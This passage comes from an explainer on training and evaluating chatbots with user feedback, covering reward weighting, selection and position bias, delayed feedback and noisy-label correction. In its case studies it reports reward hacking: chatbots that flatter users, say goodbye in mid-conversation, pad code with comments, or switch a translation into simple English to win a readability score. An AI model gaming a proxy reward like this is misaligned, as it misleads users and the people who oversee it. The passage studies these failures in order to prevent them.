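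GitHub Copilot, another coding assistant, ran into the same problem. Its developers originally aimed for the highest acceptance rate. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that this could favor many short, simple suggestions, and that programmers' feedback led the developers to add other measures, including the number of characters that programmers accept and keep. A 300-character function counts as 300 if it stays in the code and 0 if the programmer accepts it and then deletes it, while a closing bracket that stays counts as 1. GitHub's next model raised accepted-and-retained characters by 20 percent and the acceptance rate by 12 percent.

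Rewarding retained characters also has a loophole, because a programmer may leave a needless comment in the code. An early version of the model that GitHub trained with reinforcement learning wrote overly long completions with too many comments, and the developers added penalties for unnecessary commentary. This does not show that rewarding retained characters caused the problem, because the reward for that version scored the quality, relevance and helpfulness of suggestions.

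Acceptance rates are also hard to compare across versions that make different numbers of suggestions. GitHub published A/B results for three releases of next edit suggestions, a Copilot feature that proposes changes to existing code. In May, the model showed 18.8 percent fewer suggestions and its acceptance rate rose by 23.2 percent. In November, it showed 24.5 percent fewer and the rate rose by 26.5 percent. If the acceptance rate is a share of suggestions shown, total acceptances stayed level in May and fell by about 4 percent in November. Programmers hid suggestions less often after both releases, so they may well have preferred seeing fewer of them, but the acceptance rate exaggerates how much more help they got.

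GitHub's reward for training this feature came from a large reasoning model that graded each suggestion against written criteria. GitHub did not train on acceptance, but used acceptance and hiding to decide which model to release, so these user reactions remain a partly independent check on the reward.

### What Meta gained and lost with love reactions

Han and colleagues put a user signal directly into the reward. They wanted a signal that was plentiful, clearly positive or negative, and related to long-term satisfaction. To test the last point, they checked which users were still active 8 to 14 days after their first day. Love reactions predicted this better than thumbs-up votes did, even after the researchers controlled for how much people used the chatbot on their first day. But people who give love reactions may be more enthusiastic users, so the result does not show that earning more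 of these reactions would make anyone stay.

The researchers then trained P[Love], a reward model that estimates the probability that a message receives a love reaction. They started from an 8-billion-parameter language model and replaced its output layer with one that produces a single probability. Each of the million training examples contained up to ten turns of conversation, the user's latest message, the chatbot's reply, and a label of 1 for a love reaction or 0 for none. They raised the share of positive examples to 10 percent, because at the natural rate the training set would have contained only 1,000 of them. Since a missing reaction counts as a negative example, the labels have the problem that Wang and colleagues describe.

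Like thumbs votes, these labels apply to single replies rather than pairs. Han and colleagues took a public set of comparisons and kept only one reply from each pair, labeled good or bad. A reward model trained on these single replies was about 3 percent less accurate at picking the preferred reply than one trained on the pairs, and the gap became marginal above 100,000 examples. A company with plenty of votes may therefore not need comparisons. However, paid annotators had labeled every reply in this test, so it did not include the effects of users not voting.

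P[Love] predicted live reactions well. Given one message that had received a love reaction and one that had not, it scored the first higher 85 percent of the time. Han and colleagues also used it to score ten earlier versions of the chatbot on 10,000 fixed prompts. The average scores correlated at 0.95 with the changes in love reactions that Meta had measured in A/B tests. Nobody had trained those ten versions to score well on P[Love], so this result supports using P[Love] to compare candidates, but it is weaker evidence about what happens once a model is trained to raise its P[Love] score.

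Three new versions of the model differed only in the weight on P[Love], to test its effect. All three gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3, using reward models trained on annotators' judgments.

| | Love weight 0 | Love weight 0.1 | Love weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Love reactions in live use | Baseline | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
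| Refusals of acceptable requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28 percent increase in love reactions amounts to only 28 more per 100,000 messages, while helpfulness fell by 0.25 points. On the preference scale from the first section, that drop corresponds to a win rate of about 44 percent for the new version's answers under the helpfulness model. Safety violations had already increased at the lower love weight.

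People often give a love reaction as they leave, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one, as the "bye" row shows. The version with the highest love weight sometimes said goodbye in reply to unclear messages, and said it again on the next turn. Both versions trained on P[Love] asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. P[Love] was also poor at telling factual replies from false ones, and Han and colleagues concluded that it was probably useful only for tone and style. They judged the weight of 0.1 a reasonable compromise because the helpfulness score fell only slightly and they saw no repeated goodbyes.

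### Why CharacterFlywheel kept user signals out of the main reward

Another Meta team was more cautious. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model that plays AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. For each version, the team sampled recent conversations, and annotators compared alternative replies and picked the more engaging one. A reward model trained on these comparisons supplied the main reward. The team then compared the new version with the current one in a seven-day A/B test. Seven of the eight versions deployed after the public launch increased engagement, by up to 8.8 percent in how regularly people used the characters and up to 19.4 percent in how much active users did with them. Engagement is itself a proxy, since people can spend more time with a chatbot without being better off.

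The team also trained reward models to predict five user signals: whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes, gave a love reaction, gave a thumbs-up, gave a thumbs-down, or wrote feedback. It kept only the models for continuing and for thumbs-up, and used them only to select training examples. In this procedure, rejection sampling, the chatbot learns to imitate whichever of several replies the reward models rank highest. A flawed signal can do less damage here than in reinforcement learning, because it only helps choose among replies that existing models have already written. In reinforcement learning, the chatbot keeps moving toward whatever the signal scores highly.

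Nie and colleagues give four reasons for not using the user-signal models as a reward in reinforcement learning:

- **Credit goes to the wrong turn.** Users often give no thumbs-up to a clarifying question and then reward the final answer. If the support assistant asks which order a customer means, the question earns nothing, although the answer depended on it. Training on thumbs-up therefore favors long answers over questions.
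- **Votes cluster at the end.** Users tend to give a thumbs-up as a conversation closes, when thanks and compliments are common, so the model learns to flatter. The researchers liken this to the sycophancy that OpenAI found in ChatGPT.
- **Some activities attract more praise.** The ratio of positive to negative reactions differs between, for example, romantic role-play and image generation. A reward model can predict votes by recognizing the activity, without judging the reply.
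- **Earlier turns affect the vote.** A user who is already happy may reward a mediocre reply, and the reward model then learns to detect the user's mood.

The team reports these as observations and does not measure how much damage each one did. The two signals it kept had looked good in a small study, where they largely agreed with the annotator-based reward model and their scores trended upward from version 7 to version 12. But version 12 failed. On user traffic, the main reward model preferred version 12's replies to the previous version's 70.7 percent of the time, yet use per active user fell by 2.9 percent. Agreement between the signals therefore did little to protect against a mistake they shared.

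The two Meta projects' findings are compatible. Han and colleagues showed that training on love reactions produces more love reactions, and they found the same bias toward conversation endings that worried Nie and colleagues. Neither project tested whether giving a user signal a small weight improves the true outcome.

### Combining signals

Most products have several imperfect signals, and the obvious approach is to add them up with weights. Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *Choosing the Right Weights*, worked out the best weights for a recommendation system that ranks two items by users' predicted behavior. If the prediction errors for different behaviors are independent, each weight should be proportional to:

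(how much more often users show the behavior for the better item) / (variance of the error in predicting it)

Suppose a good support answer raises the predicted vote score by 0.3 compared with a bad one, with an error variance of 0.09. It also raises the predicted chance that the customer does not return with the same problem by 0.2, with an error variance of 0.02. The formula gives weights of 0.3/0.09 = 3.3 for votes and 0.2/0.02 = 10 for not returning. Not returning separates good answers from bad ones less sharply than votes do, but it should get three times the weight because the company can predict it more reliably.

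Weights chosen by intuition can do harm. Facebook once gave every emoji reaction five times the weight of a like, and internal evidence linked the angry emoji's high weight to more misinformation and toxic content.

The formula does not cover a model that learns to raise the signals. Milli and colleagues analyzed producers who manipulate users' behavior, but in their model two rivals put equal effort into manipulation, so their effects cancel out and the ranking stays the same. This result does not carry over to a support assistant, because no rival offsets the effect of its flattery.

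A reward's influence on training can also differ greatly from what its weight suggests. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, studied GRPO, a common training method in which the model writes a group of answers to each prompt. GRPO adds up each answer's weighted rewards, subtracts the group's average total and divides by the standard deviation of the totals. The resulting score determines how strongly training encourages the answer. If the rewards are uncorrelated, each weighted reward's correlation with the score equals its standard deviation divided by that of the total, so the weighted reward that varies most has the most influence.

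Suppose the company gives helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and predicted votes a weight of 0.1, and that the two scores are uncorrelated and each have a standard deviation of 1 among answers to the same question. Their weighted sum, the training signal, then has a standard deviation of √(0.7² + 0.1²) = 0.71. Its correlation is 0.99 with helpfulness and 0.14 with votes. After some training, nearly all the answers are helpful, and the standard deviation of the helpfulness score falls to 0.1, while that of the vote score stays at 1. The weighted standard deviations are now 0.07 for helpfulness and 0.1 for votes. The training signal's correlation with helpfulness falls to 0.57 and its correlation with votes rises to 0.82, so votes now dominate although the weights haven't changed.

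Ichihara and colleagues found an extreme case when they trained small models to translate English into easily readable Japanese. One reward measured accuracy and the other measured readability, and the readability scores varied more. One model learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually answered in simple English instead, with a near-perfect readability score. A separate language model preferred this model's translations to those of the untrained version only 35.6 percent of the time.

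Their remedy is to standardize each reward within the group before adding the rewards together, which raised that figure to 68.8 percent. *GDPO* (2026) recommends the same step for another reason. Suppose the assistant writes two polite answers, only one of which solves the problem. Standardizing their total rewards gives +1 and −1. If only the answer that solves the problem is polite, the result is again +1 and −1, so that answer earns nothing extra for being polite. Standardizing each reward separately gives +2 and −2 in the second case.

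Standardizing causes problems when a reward is noisy. If the predicted votes for two answers differ only by chance, dividing by their tiny standard deviation makes the difference look as important as any other. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that leaving out this division improved both the quality and the variety of a model's answers when the reward came from a noisy preference model. User signals are often even noisier, so giving each one equal influence could be worse than leaving some out.

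Another option is to limit a signal instead of weighting it. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding predicted love reactions only when the helpfulness score is already high, which should allow a goodbye at the end of a conversation but not in the middle. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a method from Moskovitz and colleagues that sets a target for each reward. The developer first trains against the reward without a limit and notes the reward score at which an independent measure of quality stops improving. The developer then trains the model to reach that score but not exceed it.

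A target that is safe when one signal is rewarded alone may be unsafe when that signal is combined with others. Suppose the support assistant can reach its friendliness target by adding a greeting to each answer, and tests show no harm. The company then adds a reward for brevity. The easiest way to earn both rewards may now be to keep the greeting and drop the last step of the cancellation instructions. The company would discover this only by testing the two rewards together.

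## Correcting for who responds and what they were shown

Whichever signal the company chooses, it hears only from customers who react, and they can react only to the answers they see. Both kinds of selection distort the data even if every vote is honest. The usual correction is to divide each reaction by its propensity, the probability that the company would record it, but that probability is hard to determine.

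### Who votes

Suppose 1,000 customers use the support assistant and 80 percent of them are satisfied. The assistant's numbers in this section are invented. Satisfied customers vote 2 percent of the time and dissatisfied customers 10 percent, so the company receives 800 × 0.02 = 16 upvotes and 200 × 0.10 = 20 downvotes. Based on these votes alone, the approval rate appears to be 44 percent. Dividing each count by its response rate gives 16/0.02 = 800 satisfied customers and 20/0.10 = 200 dissatisfied customers, which recovers the true rate of 80 percent.

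The same distortion affects training. If an upvote scores +1, a downvote −1 and silence 0, these answers average −0.004. An answer so bland that nobody votes on it would score 0 and look better. Counting each upvote 50 times and each downvote 10 times raises the average to 0.6, which is what it would be if everyone voted.

However, the company can't work out the response rates from the votes alone. It would also get 16 upvotes and 20 downvotes if only 400 customers were satisfied, 4 percent of them voted, and 3.3 percent of the other 600 did. Any number of satisfied customers from 16 to 980 is possible. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) describes this as two equations with three unknowns: the true satisfaction rate and the two response rates. Sorting conversations by topic doesn't help, because every topic has its own three unknowns.

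They tested several corrections on about 10,000 answers, 62 percent of which were good according to GPT-4's scores, which they treated as the truth. They then simulated votes in which dissatisfied users were up to ten times as likely to respond, and only 26 percent of the votes were positive. Weighting by each topic's overall response rate raised the estimate to 38 percent. When they also assumed that roughly 7 percent of satisfied users vote and that dissatisfied users are about 2.5 times as likely to, the estimate rose to 55 percent, plus or minus about 17 points.

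That success depended on a good guess of the response rate. The simulation drew satisfied users' response rates from between 2 and 12 percent, so the assumed 7 percent was exactly the average. When satisfied and dissatisfied users voted at the same rate, the estimate based on that assumption was off by 12.5 points, compared with 2.5 for the raw votes.

A safer option is for the company to pick 400 conversations at random and ask those customers whether they were satisfied. If 320 say yes, the true satisfaction rate is probably between 76 and 84 percent. Combined with the vote counts, this range implies that about 2 percent of satisfied customers vote, compared with 8 to 12.5 percent of dissatisfied ones. These estimates don't account for chance variation in the votes.

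Surveys have missing answers too. If only 240 of the 400 reply and 192 of them are satisfied, the satisfaction rate is 80 percent among those who replied but could be anywhere from 48 to 88 percent among all 400. Having reviewers read all 400 conversations avoids this, but reviewers may not judge as customers do. In *Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution* (Ferreira, Tavares and colleagues, 2026), three annotators rated 100 conversations with a cooking and DIY assistant. They agreed with one another about whether a conversation was good or bad 80 percent of the time, but with the user only 61 percent of the time.

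The company should repeat the survey after major updates because response rates could change even if the voting buttons stay the same, contrary to what Morandi and Viswanathan expect. Suppose a new version apologizes so well that dissatisfied customers vote 5 percent of the time instead of 10. Downvotes would fall from 20 to 10 and apparent approval would rise from 44 to 62 percent, although no more customers would be satisfied. Training on uncorrected votes would then reward the assistant for discouraging complaints.

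In real products, few users vote on responses, and those who do are not always unhappy. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) studied 372 Google developers who used a coding assistant. The developers voted on about 0.6 percent of some 36,000 turns. About 7 percent of their follow-up messages were negative and about 1 percent were positive, perhaps because people need to write again when an answer falls short but not when it works. Users of the cooking assistant, which asked for a rating at the end, rated 16.7 percent of 30,000 conversations. Their ratings clustered at 1 and 5 stars, but most were positive. People with strong opinions therefore seem more likely to respond, while the balance between praise and complaint varies by product. Neither study measured the satisfaction of people who gave no feedback.

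### What the system showed them

Inverse propensity weighting corrects for the system's choice of what to show. Suppose the current version gives 900 of 1,000 customers a chatty answer, which satisfies 75 percent of them, and 100 a plain one, which satisfies 80 percent. For now, assume that every customer reports the result. The company wants to know how a version that used each style half the time would perform, without releasing it. The estimate is:

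(1/n) × sum of [reward × (new version's probability of the answer / old version's probability of the answer)]

Each plain answer gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and each chatty one gets 0.5/0.9 = 0.556. The 80 satisfied customers who saw plain answers count as 400, and the 675 who saw chatty ones count as 375. The estimate is 775/1,000 = 77.5 percent, halfway between the two styles' satisfaction rates.

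The method is unbiased because the old version's probability cancels, as q did in Cursor's policy gradient. On average, each answer contributes its reward times the new version's probability of showing it. For this to hold, the probabilities must be correct, the old version must have had some chance of giving each answer the new one might give, and nothing unrecorded can have influenced both the choice of answer and the result. If staff switched angry customers to plain answers without recording it, the plain style would look worse than it is. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, notes that data from a different policy does not by itself justify a causal conclusion.

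Small propensities make the estimate unreliable. Suppose the old version used the plain style for only 1 percent of 1,000 customers, and the company wants to know what would happen if everyone got it. About ten customers saw a plain answer, and each satisfied one counts 100 times. One more or one fewer moves the estimate by 10 points. There are three common remedies, and each gives something up:

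| Method | Average estimate (truth: 80%) | Typical chance error | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic weighting | 80% | 28 points | Can exceed 100% |
| Clipping weights at 20 | 16% | 6 points | Badly biased here |
| Self-normalization | 80% | 13 points | Usually slightly biased in small samples |
| Doubly robust | 80% | 13 points | Needs a reward model |

Clipping caps the weights, which keeps rare answers from dominating the estimate but also stops them from counting fully. The cap in this example is deliberately severe, and a cap that affects few weights distorts the estimate less. Self-normalization divides by the sum of the weights instead of by n. In this example, the result is the share of satisfied customers among the ten or so who saw a plain answer, and there is no estimate if nobody saw one.

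A doubly robust estimate starts with a reward model's prediction of how the new version would do, then adds the weighted average of the model's errors on the recorded answers. The result is right on average if either the propensities or the predictions are correct. If both are wrong, it can be biased. In the table, the reward model predicts 75 percent for everyone, and even this halves the chance error. A model that predicted which customers would be satisfied would reduce it further.

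### Recording the odds and adding some randomness

If the old version always used the chatty style, the plain style's propensity is zero and no weighting can help. The company therefore needs exploration traffic, a small share of requests for which it chooses the style at random. Randomizing between the two styles for 2 percent of the 100,000 daily answers would give 1,000 customers a day a plain one. If plain answers satisfied 5 percentage points fewer customers, about 50 more customers a day would be dissatisfied. At the response rates above, plain answers would also get only about 36 votes a day. A plain answer has a 1 percent chance of appearing, and a satisfied customer has a 2 percent chance of voting. These probabilities multiply, so each upvote on a plain answer would need a weight of 5,000.

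Random selection should give plausible options a higher probability. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) gives an example in which choosing uniformly among all options often produced extremely high or low estimates from 1,000 observations, because few of the observations involved options that the new policy would use.

The company should record each probability when it makes the choice. Netflix does this for exploration traffic when it personalizes artwork and video previews, according to *Multimedia Asset Personalization via Multimodal Embeddings at Netflix* (2026). If nobody recorded the probabilities, the company can train a classifier to estimate them, as *Beyond IPS* (2026) does for advertising. However, errors in these estimates carry over into the weights. If the classifier estimates a 10 percent probability as 25 percent, the weight falls from 10 to 4.

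Even with good probability estimates, the data may contain few useful comparisons. *RAW* (2026) used public chat logs to study whether users re-engage after a model refuses a request. For some models, the estimated probability of refusal was close to 0 or 1 for most requests, so there were few similar requests with different outcomes. The study checked its results using only requests with probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9. This restriction makes the comparison more reliable but limits it to borderline requests.

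Frequent updates leave the company with data from many versions of the model. Suppose one version used the plain style 1 percent of the time, the next used it 49 percent of the time, and each served 1,000 customers. Weighting each version separately gives plain answers weights of 100 and about 2. The balanced method in *Variational Approach to Optimal IPS Estimator for Multi-logger Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) uses the average propensity across versions, here 25 percent, and gives every plain answer a weight of 4. This avoids extreme weights but assumes customers' tastes did not change between versions.

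### Position bias

People tend to look at the top of a list first, so an item's position affects how many clicks it gets. Suppose the assistant lists help articles below its answer, and 90 percent of customers look at the first link and 30 percent at the third. Article A, in first place, would interest 40 percent of customers, and article B, in third place, would interest 60 percent. A gets clicks from 0.9 × 0.4 = 36 percent of customers and B from 0.3 × 0.6 = 18 percent. Dividing each click rate by the probability that a customer looks at that link gives 40 percent for A and 60 percent for B, which correctly ranks B first.

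To learn those probabilities, the company can swap the two articles for a random group of customers. Article A's click rate falls from 36 percent in first place to 12 percent in third, so customers are three times as likely to look at the first link as the third. This ratio is enough to rank the articles. If every article always appears in the same place, the company can't tell whether an article gets clicks because of its content or its position. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) found that methods designed for randomized rankings become severely biased on such data. The company can instead use a click model, which makes assumptions about how people read a list, but its corrections are only as accurate as those assumptions. The simplest case is a side-by-side comparison of two answers, where the company can randomize which one appears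 on the left.

### Reactions that have not arrived yet

Some customers who seem not to respond will do so later. Suppose the company emails customers to ask whether an answer worked, and 60 percent eventually confirm that it did. A third of them take more than a day, so only 40 percent have confirmed after one day. If the company counts everyone else as a failure, recent answers look worse than old ones. A new version that will eventually reach 66 percent has only 44 percent after a day, so it looks much worse than the old version at 60 percent. Training on these labels favors the old version's behavior.

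To compare two versions, the company can count only confirmations from the first day for both, which gives 44 percent against 40. This is fair if customers respond equally fast to both versions. Waiting for all the reactions avoids the bias but makes the data older, which can cause the oscillations described earlier.

Delayed-feedback models, which come mainly from advertising, let a developer train on recent data. The original one, which *TWICE* (2026) describes, estimates both the probability p that a person will eventually respond and how long responses take. It treats recent silence as unfinished, not as a "no". The probability of silence so far is:

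(1 − p) + p × (probability that a response takes longer than the time elapsed)

In the example, this is 0.4 + 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.6 after one day. Customers who will confirm later contribute 0.2 to that total, so a silent customer has a one-in-three chance of still confirming. That chance falls over time, and silence counts more heavily as a failure.

Other methods reweight the labels. *MTL-MHOL* (2026) describes one by Yasui and colleagues that moves the cutoff back to a date for which the later responses are already known, then learns the weights from that older data. This method helps only if many labels are still incomplete at the cutoff.

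Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Cascaded Delay Feedback for Online Net Conversion Rate Prediction*, use weights for a model that trains continuously. Applied to the assistant, the method first records 400 successes and 600 failures for every 1,000 answers, then adds 200 late successes as new examples. The model has now trained on 600 successes and 600 failures, which suggests a rate of 50 percent. If h is the share of successes that arrive late, the weights are:

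- for successes, 1 + p × h
- for failures, (1 − p) × (1 + p × h) / (1 − p + p × h)

With p = 0.6 and h = 1/3, the weights are 1.2 and 0.8. The weighted counts are 720 and 480, which gives the correct 60 percent. But p comes from the model that is still learning and h comes from past delays, so the correction can be wrong after a sudden change in either.

An outcome recorded as a success can also later turn out to be a failure. Luo and colleagues studied purchases on the shopping app Taobao that customers later returned for refunds. Predicting purchases and refunds separately and then combining them gave totals about 4 percent too high, while a model that directly predicted purchases that would not be refunded gave totals 24 percent too high. The support assistant has a similar problem if a customer confirms that an answer worked but comes back two days later with the same complaint.

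### Why reweighting fails for long answers

Propensity weighting works best when the system chooses among a few options. A language model chooses one token at a time, so the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The weight is therefore also a product, and small differences between model versions compound across tokens.

Suppose the new version's probability for each token typically differs from the old version's by about 10 percent, in either direction. If these differences are independent, each token multiplies the average squared weight by 1.01. Over a 50-token answer, the average squared weight grows to 1.01^50, or about 1.6, so 4,000 weighted votes are worth about 2,400 unweighted ones. Over a 500-token answer, it grows to 1.01^500, or about 145, and the same votes are worth only about 28.

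Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, tested this on 4,961 real chatbot prompts and five model configurations, treating GPT-5's ratings as the truth. Self-normalized weighting picked the better of two configurations 38 percent of the time, which is worse than chance. Stabilizing the weights raised the effective sample size, a measure of how evenly the weights are spread, from under 1 percent to over 80 percent of the data, but accuracy rose to only 47 percent. Stabilizing the weights cannot supply answers missing from the data, and for configurations that differed substantially from the old one, only 19 to 49 percent of the recorded answers were of a kind that the new configuration would typically write.

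The probabilities were also unreliable. One configuration was a copy of the original model, so all its weights should have been equal and the effective sample size 100 percent, but it was 26 percent.

Landesberg and Narayan got better results by having each configuration write new answers and scoring them with a cheaper model, whose scores they calibrated against a small sample of GPT-5's ratings. This picked the better configuration 94 percent of the time. A doubly robust estimate that also used the old answers did no better. However, the 94 percent measures agreement with GPT-5, not with users, who have not voted on the new answers.

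Votes from past users remain useful for smaller decisions. *Prompt Optimization with Logged Bandit Data* (2025) uses them to choose which prompt to give a fixed language model. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (Ozolcer and Bae, 2025) uses them to study when an LLM health coach should use a tool, such as web search, and whether it should answer briefly or in detail. The study corrects for both the coach's choices and users' decisions to rate. Always using a tool had the highest estimated overall score, but it seemed to harm users with low health literacy and high confidence in their own abilities. The study had only seven users, so neither finding is reliable.

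The support company could do the same by randomly choosing a plain or chatty style for each answer, recording the probability of each style, and having the model write the text. If an update changes how the model writes either style, the old votes on that style no longer apply and the company needs new ones.

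## Estimating and correcting errors in feedback labels

Propensity weighting adjusts for votes that the company never receives, but not for votes that are wrong. A company that knows how often customers vote down good answers and vote up bad ones can correct for these mistakes, provided that the mistakes don't favor one kind of answer. The support assistant's numbers are again invented.

### What random errors cost

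Score a thumbs-up as +1 and a thumbs-down as −1, and suppose that customers press the wrong button with probability p, whatever the answer. A good answer's average score is then:

(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−1) = 1 − 2p

If each +1 or −1 vote has probability p of being wrong, good answers average 1 − 2p and bad ones average −(1 − 2p). When p is 30 percent, these averages are +0.4 and −0.4, so the learning signal is 40 percent as strong as it would be without errors. Chance variation stays about the same because each vote is still either +1 or −1. The chance error of an average is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of votes, so the company needs 1/0.4² = 6.25 times as many votes to reduce that error to 40 percent, in line with the signal.

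Reversed votes increase the number of votes needed by more when most votes would otherwise agree. Reversing 30 percent of votes turns success rates of 80 and 75 percent into approval rates of 62 and 60 percent. The gap shrinks from 5 points to 2, and votes vary more when they are closer to evenly split, so detecting the difference equally reliably takes about 8.6 times as many votes.

Matching error-free training requires smaller steps as well as more of them. Taking 2.5 times as many steps of the usual size moves the model as far on average as error-free training does, but the random part of the movement is 1.6 times as large. Taking 6.25 times as many steps, each 0.4 times the usual size, matches both the average movement and the random part.

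### Different error rates for good and bad answers

Suppose customers vote down 5 percent of good answers (d = 0.05) and vote up 40 percent of bad ones (u = 0.40). Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, showed how to correct the training loss when the two rates differ. Let L(good) be the loss if the answer counts as good, and L(bad) the loss if it counts as bad. The corrected loss is:

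- after a thumbs-up, [(1 − u) × L(good) − d × L(bad)] / (1 − d − u)
- after a thumbs-down, [(1 − d) × L(bad) − u × L(good)] / (1 − d − u)

These are the only two values that average to L(good) for every good answer and L(bad) for every bad one. In the example, a thumbs-up contributes 1.09 × L(good) − 0.09 × L(bad), and a thumbs-down contributes 1.73 × L(bad) − 0.73 × L(good).

Suppose 1,000 answers receive votes, and 700 of them are good. Customers vote up 665 good answers and 120 bad ones, and vote down 35 good answers and 180 bad ones. The corrected losses for the 785 upvotes and 215 downvotes add up to 700 × L(good) + 300 × L(bad), the same total as if every vote had been right. Real vote counts vary, so the two totals match only on average.

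The correction changes the scores +1 and −1 to +1.18 and −2.45. A thumbs-down counts for about twice as much as a thumbs-up because customers vote up so many bad answers. This gives more weight to rare but correct complaints, and also to mistaken ones. The weights grow rapidly as the sum of the two error rates approaches 100 percent. If customers voted up 90 percent of bad answers, a thumbs-down would contribute 19 × L(bad) − 18 × L(good), and a few mistaken votes could dominate an update.

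If users upvote a share u of failures and downvote a share d of successes, the share of upvotes is u + (1 − d − u) × the success rate. When two styles have the same error rates and u + d is less than 1, the style with the higher success rate still gets a larger share of upvotes. Correcting for these errors matters when the company weighs votes against something else, such as the cost of passing a customer to a human agent.

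### When the error depends on the answer

Now suppose the company compares two models. Model A is right 70 percent of the time, and customers vote up 20 percent of its bad answers. Model B is right 60 percent of the time, but its bad answers are flattering and customers vote up 60 percent of them. Both models get a thumbs-up for 95 percent of their good answers. Their approval rates are:

- A: 0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.20 = 72.5 percent
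- B: 0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.60 = 81 percent

This bias is systematic, so collecting more votes makes the mistake more likely. B comes out ahead about nine times in ten with 100 votes for each model, and almost always with 1,000.

Correcting both models with the same error rates makes the comparison less accurate. If the models answer equally many questions, customers vote up 43 percent of all bad answers. Using that figure for both gives estimated success rates of 57 percent for A and 73 percent for B, which widens B's false lead from 8.5 points to 16. Using each model's own figure, 20 percent for A and 60 percent for B, recovers the true success rates of 70 percent for A and 60 percent for B. The company therefore has to know how the error rate varies between models and between kinds of answer from a single model.

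Real feedback contains errors of this type. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied two public collections of chatbot conversations. They found that the prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than random ones, and noticed that users tended to praise a model for not refusing an improper request. Using such praise as a label would mark a harmful answer as good. *RLNVR* (2025) points out that most methods for noisy rewards assume errors that average to zero or stay within known limits, whereas real feedback is often biased in ways that change over time.

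### Checking a sample

The company can't estimate the error rates from votes alone, just as it can't estimate the response rates. It can have staff check a random sample of voted answers against the true outcome, for example by looking up whether the order was canceled. Suppose they check 200 answers and find 60 bad ones, 24 of which had a thumbs-up. The estimate of u is then 40 percent, but the true rate could easily be from 28 to 52 percent. Over that range, the corrected score for a thumbs-down would lie between −1.8 and −3.4.

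This method assumes that staff judge correctly and that the sample resembles the rest of the data, so it fails if staff are as susceptible to flattery as customers or if an update changes the error rates after the check. It can also miss rare faults. One that affects one answer in 500 is absent from about two-thirds of samples of this size, so complaints about it get only the average correction. The company can reduce this risk by checking a larger share of downvotes than upvotes and allowing for the difference when it calculates the rates.

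*CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a small set of checked labels to estimate two error rates for each answer. A network predicts these rates from the text, and the method uses them to convert each noisy label into an estimate of the true one. Training adjusts the network until the estimated labels resemble the checked labels of similar answers. The reward model then trains on a loss corrected with each answer's own error rates.

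To test this, they took three public datasets, kept 5 percent of the training labels clean and reversed some of the others. The chance of reversal depended on how another reward model scored the answer. They measured the results with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than the average. On HelpSteer, a set of answers rated for helpfulness, R² was:

- −0.19 without any correction
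- 0.08 with gold loss correction, which uses the clean labels to estimate one error rate for good answers and one for bad
- 0.10 with the corrected loss and a single error rate for all answers
- 0.34 with separate rates for every answer

The gains on the other two datasets were smaller, from 0.38 to 0.48 and from 0.65 to 0.80. An 8-billion-parameter chatbot trained against the corrected reward model was also safer, scoring 0.79 on a safety test, compared with 0.67 for one trained against the uncorrected reward model. But the errors were artificial and could be predicted from the text. A customer's error may also depend on something the text doesn't show, such as whether the customer was in a hurry.

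### Estimating how reliable each rater is

When several people judge the same answers, the company can estimate each person's error rates without knowing the correct judgments. Dawid and Skene (1979) devised the standard method, originally for clinicians who assess the same patients. It first treats the majority's view as the truth and counts how often each rater departs from it, separately for good and bad answers. It then estimates the truth again, giving more weight to the raters who seem reliable, recounts the errors, and repeats these two steps until the estimates stop changing.

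Suppose one reviewer is right 90 percent of the time and two others 60 percent. The two weaker reviewers call an answer good, and the strong one calls it bad. If half of all answers are bad, the probability that this one is bad is:

(0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4) / (0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6) = 80 percent

The reliable reviewer's complaint outweighs the other two judgments. But if only 5 percent of answers are bad, the same three judgments give a 17 percent probability that this answer is bad, and the method overrules the complaint. For a correct complaint about a rare fault to be accepted, therefore, either the reviewer must be very reliable or a second person must have noticed the fault.

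The method assumes that raters make their mistakes independently. If four out of five reviewers like flattery, it treats their agreement as the truth and rates the fifth as unreliable. Language models used as judges also tend to make the same mistakes as one another. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that nine leading models together provided only about as much information as two independent judges.

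The method also needs several raters to judge the same answers. Most customers vote on an answer that nobody else has seen, and many vote only once, so the method suits staff and paid annotators better. A simpler adjustment for customers who vote often is to compare each vote with that customer's average, much as *RLNVR* normalizes engagement for each user. This stops generous voters from having too much influence, but it can hide real failures. If a customer votes ten times, each time against a bad answer, every vote equals the average and the adjusted scores are all zero.

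Extra annotators aren't always worth paying for. Nie and colleagues had three annotators compare each pair of replies. They trained one reward model only on pairs where all three agreed, and another on every pair, using one randomly chosen annotator's label. Both models picked the preferred reply about 71 percent of the time on unanimous pairs, up from 67 percent before training. The team warns that factual tasks may need stricter agreement. But keeping only unanimous pairs would discard those where the annotators disagreed because only one noticed a fault, and it wouldn't remove a bias that all three share.

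### Discarding votes that look wrong

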